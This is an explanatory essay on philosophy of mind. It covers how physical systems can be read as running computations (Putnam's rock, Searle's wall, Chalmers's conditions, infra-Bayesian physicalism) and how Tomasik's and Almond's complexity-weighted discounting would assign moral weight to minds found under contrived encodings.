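# Moral concern for minds encoded in unusual ways: graded discounting and symmetry arguments

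## What is an observer encoding, and what makes one unusual?

An encoding, or reading, is a rule that maps the states of a physical system to the states of a computation or an observer. Encodings matter to anyone who thinks a mind is a pattern rather than a particular kind of stuff, because the patterns they find in a brain, a computer or a cloud of gas depend on the rule they use. Under a long enough rule, almost any object contains almost any mind. An agent that cares about the welfare of minds therefore has to decide whether those that appear only under a very contrived rule count, and if so, how much.

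An observer here is any subject of experience. An observer may live for decades while an object matches it only for an instant, so it often helps to use a smaller unit, the observer-moment. This is one brief stretch of one observer's experience, such as a second of tasting coffee.

### Minds as patterns

Functionalism is the view that what a system does, not what it is made of, determines which mental states it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple theory of pain as an example. On this theory, pain is whatever state tends to be caused by bodily injury and tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state, anxiety, and, if no stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. In humans, the firing of certain nerve fibres may play this role. If a silicon state plays it in a Martian, the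 Martian can be in pain too.

In the 1960s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed an early version of functionalism that ties minds directly to computation. It treats a creature as a machine with a table of instructions, each of the form "in state S with input I, go to state S′ and produce output O", and it treats mental states as states in that table. Since the same program can run on different hardware, so can the same mind. Most later functionalists instead define mental states by their causal roles in a psychological theory, but the idea that a mind is something like a program remains common, and this is the idea that makes encodings a problem.

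### What it takes to run a program

A program is a mathematical object and a laptop is a lump of metal and plastic, so a functionalist of this kind needs an account of what it means for the lump to run the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes one of the earliest, the simple mapping account, which also goes back to Putnam. A physical system performs a computation if it meets two conditions:

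- There is a mapping from the system's physical states (or from groups of them) to the states of the computation.
- Whenever the system is in a physical state that maps to one computational state, it goes on to a physical state that maps to the next.

In an ordinary computer, the mapping counts any voltage below a threshold as 0 and any voltage above it as 1, and the same rule applies across the whole chip.

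The two conditions are too easy to meet. Suppose a rock in the morning sun warms from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and then T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101, which is what a simple logic gate produces when it keeps inverting its own output. Under the simple mapping account, the rock has computed, even though it only got warmer and the alternation came from the mapping. There are sixteen ways to assign 0s and 1s to four temperatures, so someone free to choose the mapping can get any four-digit binary string from the same rock. Nearly everyone wants to say that laptops and brains compute but rocks and buckets of water do not. Kersten (2026), in *Neal G. Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini’s The Physical Signature of Computation*, remarks that this answer is harder to justify than one might expect.

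### Five gas molecules and a bag of popcorn

Brian Tomasik, who writes on the ethics of suffering, gives a slightly more complex example using a Turing machine, an idealised computer in which a head moves along a tape of squares, reading and rewriting symbols according to a fixed table of instructions. If the machine uses only three squares, five numbers describe it completely at any moment: the contents of the three squares, the machine's internal state, and the position of the head. In Tomasik's example, five gas molecules drifting about a room each stand for one of these numbers.

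Suppose the machine flips the digit under its head and then moves one square to the right, and suppose the tape at the start reads 1, 1, 0. Over three time steps the molecules have to "mean" the following:

| Time | Molecule 1 (first square) | Molecule 2 (second square) | Molecule 3 (third square) | Molecule 4 (internal state) | Molecule 5 (head position) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
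| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Nothing in the gas corresponds to flipping a digit or moving right, because the molecules just go wherever their collisions send them. So the encoding has to list what each molecule's position means at every step. For example, if molecule 3 starts at the point (2.402347, 4.12384, 0.283001), one entry says that molecule 3 at that point means a 0 in the third square. Fourteen more entries like this complete the encoding, and under it the gas passes through exactly the states of the machine. The gas also meets the second condition of the simple mapping account, because no arrangement of the molecules recurs and each was in fact followed by the one that maps to the machine's next state.

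Whoever writes the dictionary must already know how the machine runs, since the fifteen meanings are the fifteen cells of the table. We can read the same gas as a different machine by changing only the meanings. The gas contributes only distinct positions, and David Manheim points out in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* that whole numbers would also work. If 1 stands for the first step of a program, 2 for the second, and so on, a list of integers "implements" the program in the same sense.

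Tomasik observes that knowing the state of an ordinary mind helps us predict what will happen next, while finding a mind in an unusual encoding does not. If someone learns that the thirst signals in a dog's brain are firing, they can predict that the dog will soon look for its water bowl. But learning that a wall contains a thirsty dog under some dictionary doesn't help them predict where any of the wall's molecules will go next, because the dictionary only covers what has already happened.

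Michael Johnson, a critic of functionalism, applied the point to ethics with the example of a shaken bag of popcorn. Under one mapping, the tumbling kernels simulate the brain of a sleepy cat. Under another, the same kernels in the same few seconds simulate suffering on the scale of several genocides. Johnson's version in *Against Functionalism* (2017) has a torture victim who is present under some readings and absent under others, and he asks whether the person who shook the bag tortured anyone. He thinks that someone who equates minds with computations has no clear answer, and that the difficulty extends far beyond popcorn because there is no principled way to say which computation any physical system is performing. That last claim is contested, and many philosophers have tried to find such a way. The popcorn example adds valence to the gas example, meaning how good or bad an experience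 is for the one who has it. The mappings differ on whether anyone is there at all, and also on whether that someone is comfortable or in agony.

### From a brain to a wall

No clear line separates contrived readings from ordinary ones. Even interpreting a living brain requires a rule, such as that a neuron's firing rate represents the strength of a signal. That rule is short, though, and stays the same over time.

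If the same organisation is implemented in silicon, the rule is about voltages. Digital hardware also allows a little more choice of rule. By the usual convention, an operation that takes 0001 and 0001 to 0010 is the sum 1 + 1 = 2. If we read the digits from right to left, the same operation takes 8 and 8 to 4, and if we instead swap the 0s and 1s, it takes 14 and 14 to 13. Each of these three rules can be stated in a sentence, so an encoding can be ambiguous without being contrived.

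For a mirror-image brain, the rule needs one more short instruction, to flip the brain back. In *Does it feel any different to be reverse chiral life*, Jessica Taylor imagines a universe whose physics does not distinguish between mirror images (ours does, as physicists showed in 1957). She argues that mirror-image people there would feel no different from anyone else, since the neural patterns that go with each experience would be the same apart from the reflection. The encoding has changed, but it is very hard to believe that anything of moral importance has changed with it.

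A brain simulation that runs under encryption is a more unusual case, which Taylor discusses in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (2025). Here the rule must include a secret key, and anyone without the key sees only random-looking strings.

The philosopher John Searle claims that his wall runs WordStar, an old word-processing program, because some pattern in its molecules' movements has the same form as the program. James Blackmon describes and attacks this claim in *Searle's Wall* (2013). Putnam had offered a proof of something similar for every ordinary open system. The rule needed to interpret the wall as WordStar, or as a person, is an enormous version of the gas dictionary. The wall is the extreme case of an unusual encoding, in which the rule is so long or contrived that most of the structure comes from the rule rather than the object.

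### Measuring contrivance

"Long or contrived" is vague, and the usual proposal for making it precise is Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K of a string of digits is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that produces the string. A string of a million digits that repeats 01 has a tiny K, because a short program can print "01" half a million times. If the million digits come from coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than one that contains the whole string and prints it, so K is about a million.

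Most strings are like the coin tosses. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. Switching from one language to another changes K by at most the length of a program that translates between them.

We can apply this to an encoding by looking for the shortest program that turns a complete description of the physical system into a step-by-step description of the computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a similar account by Millhouse (2019), in which acceptable mappings are those that keep such a program as short as possible. For a laptop, the program contains the voltage rule and the layout of the chip, and its length is the same whether the laptop runs for a second or a year. For the gas, the program needs a dictionary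 that grows by five entries with every step. But a program can also ignore the gas and work out the machine's run from scratch, so the shortest program for a contrived reading is never much longer than the shortest program that produces the computation by itself. A reading that reaches this limit uses no information about the object.

A commenter on Manheim's essay suggested turning this into a fraction. Suppose we record one second of a meditating person's nervous system as a string of digits, and record a sandstorm in the same way. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that prints the meditator's string when given the sandstorm's record as input, and the denominator is the length of the shortest program that prints it with no input. If the fraction is close to 0, the sand in some sense carries the meditator's experience. If it is close to 1, as the commenter expected, the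 program itself supplies nearly all the information. The commenter acknowledged that the fraction depends on how brains and sandstorms are written down as digits, and it isn't obvious how to settle that without appealing to what a human reader finds natural.

K is a good candidate because it measures what the rule has to supply. But it measures only the rule's length, so K can be low even when the rule would take longer than the age of the universe to run or is practically impossible to find.

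### Why this is a moral question

Loose concepts are often harmless. We can say that a block of marble contains every statue a sculptor could carve from it, and nobody thinks that breaking the block destroys a thousand masterpieces. Looseness matters more when the concept is that of a mind, because an agent who cares about welfare has reason to care about every mind that exists.

An agent who counts every reading in full cannot rank any two acts. Suppose the agent must choose between shaking a bag of popcorn and leaving it on the shelf. Under one mapping, the shaken bag holds a torture victim and the still bag a contented cat. Another mapping with equal standing reverses them, so the agent can't call shaking worse on the basis of the first. Adding up the happiness and misery across all readings doesn't help either. If the readings have no upper limit, each outcome contains infinite amounts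 of both, and the difference between them is undefined. The same problem arises in choosing between feeding a hungry child and letting the child starve, because the air in the room supports all the same readings in either case.

Some rule about which encodings count, and for how much, is therefore unavoidable for anyone who locates minds in computations. The main proposals are these:

- Exclude unusual encodings altogether, on the ground that they are not real implementations. Chalmers (1994), in *On implementing a computation*, requires the causal structure of the system to mirror the formal structure of the computation, and argues that implementation then ceases to be trivial.
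- Keep them but count them for less. This is graded discounting, which gives a mind less moral weight the more complex the encoding needed to find it.
- Treat all observers alike. According to the equal-concern argument, the encoding does not alter the experience, so it should not alter the concern owed to the observer; a question that Tomasik, in *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, puts about minds of different construction, whether you could tell from the inside which of them you were, pushes in this direction.
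- Let the contrived readings cancel. In opposite-reading cancellation they come in matching pairs, one happy and one suffering, that sum to zero; the related constant-background argument holds that they are available whatever an agent does, and so drop out of every choice.

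## Can unusual encodings simply be ruled out?

If a wall contains no minds, however we read it, an agent needs neither a discount for contrived minds nor an argument that they cancel out. Many functionalists would like to say that it contains none. The obstacle is Hilary Putnam's proof, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, realises every finite automaton.

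### Putnam's rock

A finite-state automaton is a machine with a finite set of states and a table that gives the state to follow each one. The simplest kind takes no input, so its starting state settles its whole run. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs Putnam's proof for this kind:

1. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because electromagnetic and gravitational signals from natural clocks keep reaching it.
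2. Watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Put all the total states it passes through in the first minute into a set s₁, those of the second minute into s₂, and so on up to s₇. By step 1, no state belongs to two sets.
3. Choose an automaton. Putnam's alternates between A and B, so over seven minutes it should run ABABABA.
4. Let the rock count as being in state *a* whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in state *b* whenever it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆. Map *a* to A and *b* to B.
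5. Argue that being in *a* causes the rock to go into *b*. Someone who knew the rock's exact state, the laws of nature and everything acting on the rock from outside could work out that *b* would follow.

The warming rock example in the previous section used only the middle steps of this recipe. Steps 1 and 5 extend that example, which had just four temperatures, to any object, any automaton without input and a run of any length, and they also cover causation. If running the right automaton is enough for a mind, the rock has every mind that can be produced this way.

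Searle's wall is the popular version of the argument, with much less detail. Searle concludes that computation is an observer's description, not a feature of the physics. Computation in this sense can't be what minds are made of, so *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) takes the argument to refute machine consciousness, not to show that rocks think. A functionalist can't accept Searle's conclusion and keep their view unchanged. Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, points out that a theory of consciousness has to explain an observer's point of view, so appealing to one starts a regress. Making consciousness depend on an observer would also mean that I could change whether you are conscious by describing you differently.

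### Chalmers's conditions

Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states, so he objects to the rock's transitions rather than to the gerrymandered states in step 4. He argues that the transitions are the wrong kind of fact, because a system implements "A goes to B" only if it would go into *b* whenever it was in *a*, however it got there.

This requires reliable transitions. A rock is affected by its surroundings, so a slightly warmer breeze at 12:03 might have sent it through states that belong to none of Putnam's sets. Step 5 avoids the problem only by assuming that we know the outside conditions for the whole of the next minute. Chalmers replies that making this assumption is hardly more interesting than fixing the rock's next state and then noting that it is fixed.

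It also requires counterfactual robustness. Suppose the automaton's table contains the lines C → D and D → E, which this run never reaches. Step 4 gives C no physical states, so nothing makes it true that the rock would have gone from C to D if it had been in C. Putnam has matched only a trace, the list of states in one run, but an automaton also includes the transitions that run doesn't use.

Chalmers then shows that both requirements are surprisingly easy to meet. Suppose the rock contains a clock and a dial. The clock is a part that reliably steps through a sequence whatever happens around it (radioactive decay might do), and the dial is a part that stays wherever someone sets it, such as a mark on the surface. Let [i, j] be the state with the clock at position i and the dial at position j. With the dial at 1, the rock goes through [1,1], [2,1], [3,1] and so on, and we map these to the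 successive states of the automaton's actual run. If that run doesn't include state C, we map [1,2] to C, and [2,2] and [3,2] to the states that follow it, D and E. Then if the dial had been at 2, the rock would have gone from C to D. So any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input.

Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are far too simple to describe a mind. Their structure is only a few sequences of states that never branch, and a videotape of someone's life has that much structure. Inputs add branches, but they don't fully solve the problem. Suppose one machine outputs zero whatever number it receives, and another checks whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If we give the simple machine a dial and a device that records its inputs, it implements the prime-tester, because every history of inputs now leaves it in a distinct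 state that we can label as we please. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but thinks we must accept it as long as states have no inner parts.

So he adds structured states. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, each state is a list of components, like the squares of a Turing machine's tape. Each component must occupy its own region of the object and change in the right way for every combination of values the others might take. This blocks step 4, because we can no longer group states of the whole rock into convenient sets. It also rules out the five gas molecules from the previous section. Molecule 1 starts by representing a 1, which the machine flips to 0. If the square had held a 0, the machine would have written a 1. The dictionary has no entry for that case, and even if we added one, nothing about the collisions would move the molecule to a place that means 1.

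One can still cheat by having every component record the values of all the others at every step. With three components, the records triple in length each time, so after 100 steps they are 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) times longer. A brain has vastly more components, so an object that imitated one this way would reach the limits of the universe within a fraction of a second of brain time. Chalmers admits that such objects meet his conditions and thinks they shouldn't. He suggests also requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details open.

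The rule that each component has its own region matters because, as Chalmers shows, without it the requirements for structured automata reduce to those for unstructured ones. Yet the rule may be too strict, because a computer with virtual memory moves its variables around the hardware as space allows. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a newer result by Sutter and colleagues, which shows that, under minimal conditions, every neural network implements every algorithm if there is no limit on how we translate between their states. The match even covers what would have happened if the algorithm's variables had been different. Causal tests therefore exclude contrived readings only if the mapping is limited in some way, and it is hard to say how tight the limit should be, which is one reason to treat simplicity as a matter of degree.

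### When the mapping does the work

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposes a different kind of limit in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). To use a waterfall to choose chess moves, we would need a procedure that turns a chess position into a question about the waterfall and turns the answer back into a move. Aaronson thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any such procedure would solve the chess problem by itself, so we could play equally well without the waterfall. With a real chess computer, reading the move off the screen takes almost no work compared with finding it.

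This detects a case that the length of the rule does not. A quite short program can ignore the wall and do all the computing needed to run the mind itself.

Aaronson's point concerns what we could use the waterfall for. It doesn't prove that the waterfall lacks the computation, and he doesn't claim to have proved that no clever reduction exists. Someone who thinks an experience needs no user could accept his point and still say that the right states occur in the water. To answer that person, we need Chalmers's conditions or something like them.

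### Deleting what never runs

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, grants that Putnam's rock matches only a trace. He thinks a trace is enough.

Bishop imagines a robot, R1, whose program satisfies Chalmers's conditions and which looks at a red square for as long as it is switched on. A second robot, R2, passes through the same states but gets them from an arbitrary physical system under Putnam's mapping. Because R1's input never changes, it takes one path at each fork in its program and never uses the others. Bishop deletes the unused paths one by one until R1's states form a single unbranching line, which he thinks makes it a copy of R2. If R1 sees bright red and R2 sees nothing, the red must fade or vanish as the paths are deleted. But each deletion removes only code that wasn't going to run, and it's very hard to believe that this could change what R1 sees.

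On his site Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives a version that doesn't rely on strange mappings. Suppose a complex Python program R is conscious when it runs on input X. We know X, so we can write its values directly into the code to get R′. Some branches of R′ will never run, so we can delete them to get R″. R″ does roughly what R did on that input, without the overhead of branching, but on Chalmers's view it is less conscious.

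According to Bishop, Chalmers answers that R2 has lost its sensitivity to input and merely acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop replies that if R1's sensor broke and its image store got stuck on the red square, R1 would report red whatever was in front of it, but its program would read the same numbers as before, so its experience shouldn't change. This seems to me the weakest part of Bishop's case, because R1 would still behave differently if the contents of the store changed. Chalmers had already made much the same point about people who are blind, deaf and paralysed, whose brains would still respond if something stimulated the visual cortex.

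A better reply accepts that the deletions are harmless. R″ has no unused branches, but it still computes a value, stores it and uses it in the next operation, which a rock under Putnam's mapping does not do. To get from R″ to the rock, we would have to replace operations that *do* run with a playback of their results. Even if deleting idle code is harmless, that gives us no reason to think this replacement is harmless too. So one can agree with Tomasik that R″ is as conscious as R and still deny that the rock is conscious.

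*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) turns a similar thought into the condition that counterfactuals matter when they belong to parts that are active in the actual run. Its example is a register that the system reads and writes at every step. If we had set the register to another value, later states would have differed, and this counterfactual concerns a component that helps produce the present state. A recording fails the condition because it has too few counterfactuals. Olympia, a machine from a 1989 paper by the philosopher Tim Maudlin, also fails because its counterfactuals depend on machinery that is idle throughout the run.

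This is the best answer to Bishop that I know of, though it leaves some discomfort. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) observes that computation depends on what would have happened in other circumstances, while consciousness doesn't seem to. The active-parts condition makes this dependence less mysterious but doesn't remove it. Tomasik prefers to let counterfactual robustness raise or lower a reading's weight. He thinks it should count for something, because otherwise a windless day in London would fully implement a program that sends Santa Claus to New York when London is windy and has the Earth go round the sun when it isn't.

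### Starting from physics instead

Johnson, whose popcorn example appeared in the previous section, would not base a theory of experience on computation. He argues that as long as no fact settles which computation a system performs, people who disagree about suffering have no way to resolve their disagreement. He therefore thinks a theory should derive experiences directly from physical properties, for example by identifying them with patterns in the electromagnetic field. On that theory, reinterpreting the popcorn's states could not add a torture victim, because it would not change the popcorn's field.

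*Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* sets out a further argument for this approach, based on a talk by the writer cube_flipper. "SI" is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours shorter programs. To predict what we observe, we need a model of physics, a rule specifying what it is like to be a given region of space and time, and a pointer to our own region. A physical rule only has to pick out something like a field pattern. A computational rule is longer because it has to start from the same physics and then interpret logic gates, machine code and software, so we should prefer the physical rule.

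The essay questions this argument, I think rightly. The layers make the rule longer only if it describes each one separately, and a short general definition of implementation would cover them all. The essay says that such a definition probably exists but concedes that implementation is still an unsolved technical problem. A commenter adds that physical rules may grow too, because if someone's mind keeps moving from one material to another, a physical theory has to specify what a mind in each new material feels.

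Field theories also face a problem with evidence. If we altered the field in someone's brain but left the brain's computations intact, the person would say that nothing felt different. A field theorist can answer that the person is mistaken, but a theorist who dismisses people's reports whenever they conflict with the theory gives up much of our evidence about experience.

Percy finds that every current computational theory comes under pressure to weaken at least one of three claims: that the mind's computations make a difference to what we do, that any suitable material can host a mind, and that only a modest number of things are conscious. Adopting a physical criterion rules out rocks and popcorn, but it means giving up the second claim. It may also rule out a faithful silicon copy of a brain, which is a serious drawback for anyone who cares about digital minds.

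### A formal test without a dictionary

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel keep the notion of computation but don't need an interpreter to map physical states to computational ones. Their agent has joint beliefs about what programs output and what the physical world is like. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform converts these into beliefs about which computations the universe runs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the world would have looked different had the program's output been different.

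*Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* uses 7 × 9 to illustrate when the universe has run a computation. If anyone has entered it into a working calculator, or laid out 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid, the history of the world is consistent only with the answer 63. If nothing anywhere depends on the answer, the history of the world is equally consistent with 42, and the universe hasn't run the computation.

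The simplest case is a program that outputs either 0 or 1. Let P₀ and P₁ be the probabilities of the various physical outcomes given each output, and let d be the total variation distance between them (the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event). Then

probability that the universe does not run the program ≤ 1 − d.

If the two outputs lead to entirely different outcomes, d is 1 and the universe certainly runs the program. If the output makes no difference to anything, d is 0 and the upper bound on the probability is 1, which rules nothing out.

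The wall is an example of that last case. Its molecules would move in the same way whatever WordStar did, so the test gives us no reason to think that the wall runs WordStar. But the test can't rule this out either. Kosoy and Appel's transform can establish that a computation runs but never that it doesn't, because a closer look at the small-scale physics might always reveal a dependence.

This restricts what the agent can value, because the agent prepares for the worst case that its beliefs allow. If it disliked some computation, the worst case would include that computation whatever the agent did, so the dislike couldn't guide its choices. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that running more computations never makes things worse, which they call the monotonicity principle. A selfish agent must then regard death as the worst possible outcome, and can never regard an extra copy of itself as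 bad, however miserable the copy is. An agent that cares about other things can't regard any world as worse than one where everything that matters has been destroyed.

Kosoy and Appel find this odd, since people can easily imagine such worlds. They list four possible responses, starting with the one they find most plausible:

- Humans are not perfect physicalists, so the principle doesn't bind them.
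- Something is wrong with the formalism.
- An agent can never be certain that death is the end, so it needn't treat dying as the worst case.
- We should accept the principle and its consequences.

I don't see how the principle can apply to contrived minds. Someone who accepts it and worries that shaking the popcorn creates a torture victim would have to believe that adding the victim makes the world no worse.

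*Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* removes the principle with a "conservative" transform, which builds the agent's beliefs from the possibilities in which the physical world determines as little as possible about computations. The agent can then disvalue some computations. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair and expected it to interfere with learning, because a more detailed picture of the world might no longer refine the agent's beliefs about which computations run. They also leave open how objective the verdicts about which computations run are. If an agent's hypothesis already asserts a program's output, that output automatically counts as physically manifest.

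### Which encodings survive

Chalmers's conditions rule out the wall, the gas and the popcorn as hosts for complex minds, and Aaronson's point explains why reading minds into them seems so empty. Kosoy and Appel's original test gives no support for minds in these systems, but doesn't rule them out. Recordings fail too, because changing one frame has no effect on the next. Chalmers's conditions would also exclude a program whose unused branches have been removed, but Bishop and Tomasik have the stronger argument on this case, and the active-parts condition gives a reason to include it.

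Many unusual encodings pass this test. A mirror-image brain does, and so does a chip with its 0s and 1s swapped, because relabelling the states doesn't change what causes what. One object can also pass more than once. Chalmers accepts that a computer running two suitable programs would have two minds, and he suggests attributing a mind to a system together with an automaton rather than to the system alone. It can still be unclear where the system begins and ends. In Percy's example, a laptop displays a maths question, and a robot reads the screen and speaks the answer. We can call this one algorithm or two, and he doesn't think there is a physical reason to prefer either description.

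An encrypted brain simulation also meets Chalmers's conditions, even though nobody without the key could find the mind in it. His conditions concern what causes what inside the object, and an object can have the right causal structure even if the rule that maps its states to the mind's is very long or practically impossible to discover. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* accepts more generally that if a bizarre system satisfies the correct theory of consciousness, its strangeness is no argument against its being conscious. Whether its strangeness could be a reason to care about it less is a separate question.

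## How does graded discounting work?

Graded discounting gives each reading of an object its own weight instead of sorting readings into real and unreal ones. In Tomasik's version, on his site Reducing Suffering, every reading counts at once. A mind that appears only under a contrived reading therefore adds something to the total, but usually very little.

### The formula

Let p be a physical system. Tomasik allows any part of the universe here, such as a pilot's brain between 10:00 and 10:01 or one minute of a solar flare. Its moral value is

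value of p = Σᵢ V(c(p, i)) × w(p, i, c(p, i))

where the sum runs over every possible encoding i, and:

- c(p, i) is the computation that p performs under encoding i. If p is the five gas molecules and i is their dictionary of fifteen meanings, c(p, i) is the three-step run of the Turing machine.
- V(c) is the moral value of that computation, positive for a pleasant experience and negative for an unpleasant one.
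- w is the weight of encoding i for this system. Tomasik requires the weights for any one system to add up to 1.

The values V come from the person making the judgement. Tomasik suggests starting with cases that person already has a view on and extending the pattern to unfamiliar systems. In his example, a minute of drowning scores −50 and a minute of burning alive −400. Another option is to reason from general principles about how much processes such as aversion or memory matter. Tomasik doesn't expect any instrument to confirm the numbers, because he thinks there are no facts about consciousness beyond the physical facts.

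He suggests making the weight w proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that carries out the reading. Every extra bit halves the weight. Powers of two are a natural choice because the number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit, so if the weight fell more slowly, the infinitely many long programs would together outweigh the short ones. Under the usual technical condition that no valid program is the beginning of another, the weights of all programs add up to at most 1. If we write a program by tossing a coin for each bit, 2⁻ᴷ is the chance that the first K tosses spell out that program.

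Tomasik also applies the idea to everyday concepts. Suppose a system shows "reinforcement" if it does X and then keeps doing X to a greater degree. A falling ball fits if X is falling, since it falls faster and faster. A ball that hits the ground after five seconds also fits if X means "falling before the five-second mark or lying on the ground after it" and the degree is how long the ball has lain there. The second definition gets less weight because joining two unrelated things with an "or" makes it longer.

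### What else affects the weight

Chalmers treats reliability and counterfactual robustness as requirements for implementing a computation at all. In Tomasik's scheme, a reading that fails these requirements can still count, at a reduced weight. The strictest setting would give zero weight to any reading that misses a branch, but Tomasik resists this because of his argument about deleting idle code.

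Tomasik also considers how natural a representation is. Putting one atom next to another is a fairly direct way of computing 1 + 1 = 2, while a chip that does the same sum in binary needs a convention about what its digits mean. One could similarly argue that a brain's firing rates represent magnitudes more naturally than a computer's binary numbers do. He has two reservations. The convention makes the rule longer, and K should already include that extra length. Natural quantities can also be ambiguous. If a computer stored its numbers as piles of little balls, a pile of seven might represent a rank in a queue, a position in a list or the seconds since something last happened.

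How the piles are used might narrow this down, and Tomasik thinks a learning machine's responses to its own reward signals can do the same. *Computation in Context* (2024) also argues that there can be non-arbitrary reasons to describe a system under one labelling scheme rather than another.

Tomasik gives no rule for combining these factors. If we multiply them, K will usually dominate. Cutting a reading's weight to a thousandth for unreliability has about the same effect as adding ten bits to its rule, and a contrived rule for a brain-sized computation could easily be billions of bits longer than an ordinary one. Reliability and robustness would matter mainly between readings whose rules are similar in length, unless failing on either one could reduce a reading's weight to zero.

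### A brain and a rock

Suppose a brain has one reading of 10 bits and two of 20 bits each, while a rock has three of 1,000 bits each. Real readings would be much longer, but small numbers make the effect of Tomasik's requirement easier to see.

| Reading | K | Weight without the requirement (2⁻ᴷ) | Weight if each system's weights sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, short reading | 10 bits | about 0.00098 | about 0.998 |
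| Brain, each longer reading | 20 bits | about 0.00000095 | about 0.00097 |
| Rock, each reading | 1,000 bits | about 9 × 10⁻³⁰² | 1/3 |

Without the requirement, the brain's short reading counts for 2⁹⁹⁰ (about 10²⁹⁸) times as much as any reading of the rock, and adding the requirement lowers that factor to only three.

Suppose the brain's short reading is someone enjoying lunch (+10) and its two longer readings are torture victims (−100 each). Two of the rock's readings are torture victims (−100 each), and the third is a contented person (+20). Without the requirement, the brain is worth about +0.0096 and the rock about −1.7 × 10⁻²⁹⁹, so an agent can ignore the rock. With the requirement, the brain is worth about +9.8 and the rock −60, so an agent who had to choose between preserving the brain and eliminating the rock would eliminate the rock.

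The requirement makes sense if weights are like probabilities, and Tomasik says that they are "in some sense". Many scientific theories fit the same data, scientists favour the simpler ones, and the probabilities of the rival theories sum to 1. But at most one of those theories can be true, whereas one object can hold several minds. Suppose a computer runs two equally happy people, each with a 10-bit reading, and we count no other readings. Under the requirement, each person gets a weight of one half, so adding the second person to the machine adds no value, although running her on a separate machine would double the total.

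Dropping the requirement also creates a problem, because the discount then makes some ordinary people count less than others. If one person's brain takes 10 bits to read and another's takes 11, the second person counts half as much as the first. With the requirement, each brain's main reading gets nearly all of that brain's weight, so the two people count almost equally.

These results depend heavily on which readings we include. Tomasik's sum includes all encodings, and some encodings of a rock are simple, such as reading it as a machine that goes from one state to another and stops. Suppose this reading takes 20 bits and has no moral value. If we add it to the rock's list and make the weights sum to 1 again, it gets almost all the weight, and the weight of each 1,000-bit mind drops from a third to about 10⁻²⁹⁵. Adding the same reading to the brain's list barely changes the weight of the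 person at lunch.

Every object has dull readings, since a short program can ignore the object and print the two-state run. Before we apply the requirement, the weights of any object's readings therefore add up to between 2⁻²⁰ and 1. Dividing by that total changes a comparison between two objects by a factor of at most about a million, far less than 2⁹⁹⁰. People sharing a computer also no longer dilute each other's weight, because the dull readings already hold nearly all of the total, and a realistic reading of a person, which takes far more than 20 bits, adds very little to it.

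The requirement that weights sum to 1 therefore matters most to someone who first discards every reading without a mind in it and then rescales the remaining weights to meet it. This commits them to the view that each object has one unit of mind to divide among its readings, however hard its minds are to find. Anyone who wants to discount minds in a rock relative to minds in a brain should either keep the readings without a mind or drop the requirement.

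### Almond's algorithm detectors

Paul Almond, a former programmer and computing teacher who writes on philosophy of mind, independently reached a similar idea. He uses the term "algorithm detector" for a program that finds an algorithm in a physical system. If a short detector can find a mind in an object, he expects many others to find it too, but if only a very long one can, he expects successful detectors to be rare. The smaller the share of all possible detectors that find something like a given mind, the less "measure" Almond gives that mind.

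Almond counts every program that finds a mind, while Tomasik uses only the length K of the shortest. The results are usually close because, by a theorem of algorithmic information theory, the total weight of all programs that produce a given output is within a constant factor of 2⁻ᴷ. Tomasik uses the weight to decide how much to care about a mind, whereas Almond's measure is meant to give the probability that an observer finds itself in a given situation. In this, Almond's measure resembles UDASSA, Wei Dai's theory that weights each observer-moment by the length of the programs that output it.

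Almond defended his view in the comments on steven0461's *Taking Occam Seriously* (2009), a post recommending Almond's essays. The commenter SilasBarta proposed a cut-off instead of a gradual discount, arguing that once the detector is as complex as the algorithm it finds, the detector itself is really supplying the algorithm. Almond replied that it would be odd if a mind corresponding to a program of 10²¹ bits were fully conscious when a detector of 10²¹ bits could find it but ceased to exist when the detector needed one more bit.

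SilasBarta answered that nobody would accept a computer if they had to check every answer by hand. Almond agreed that he would want his money back, but said he would also want it back if the detector were one bit shorter than the program, or even much shorter.

SilasBarta also pointed out that the rule for reading random motion has to keep growing, as the gas dictionary does. Almond replied that we might only be interested in ten seconds of a computation, which a fixed rule, however complex, can cover.

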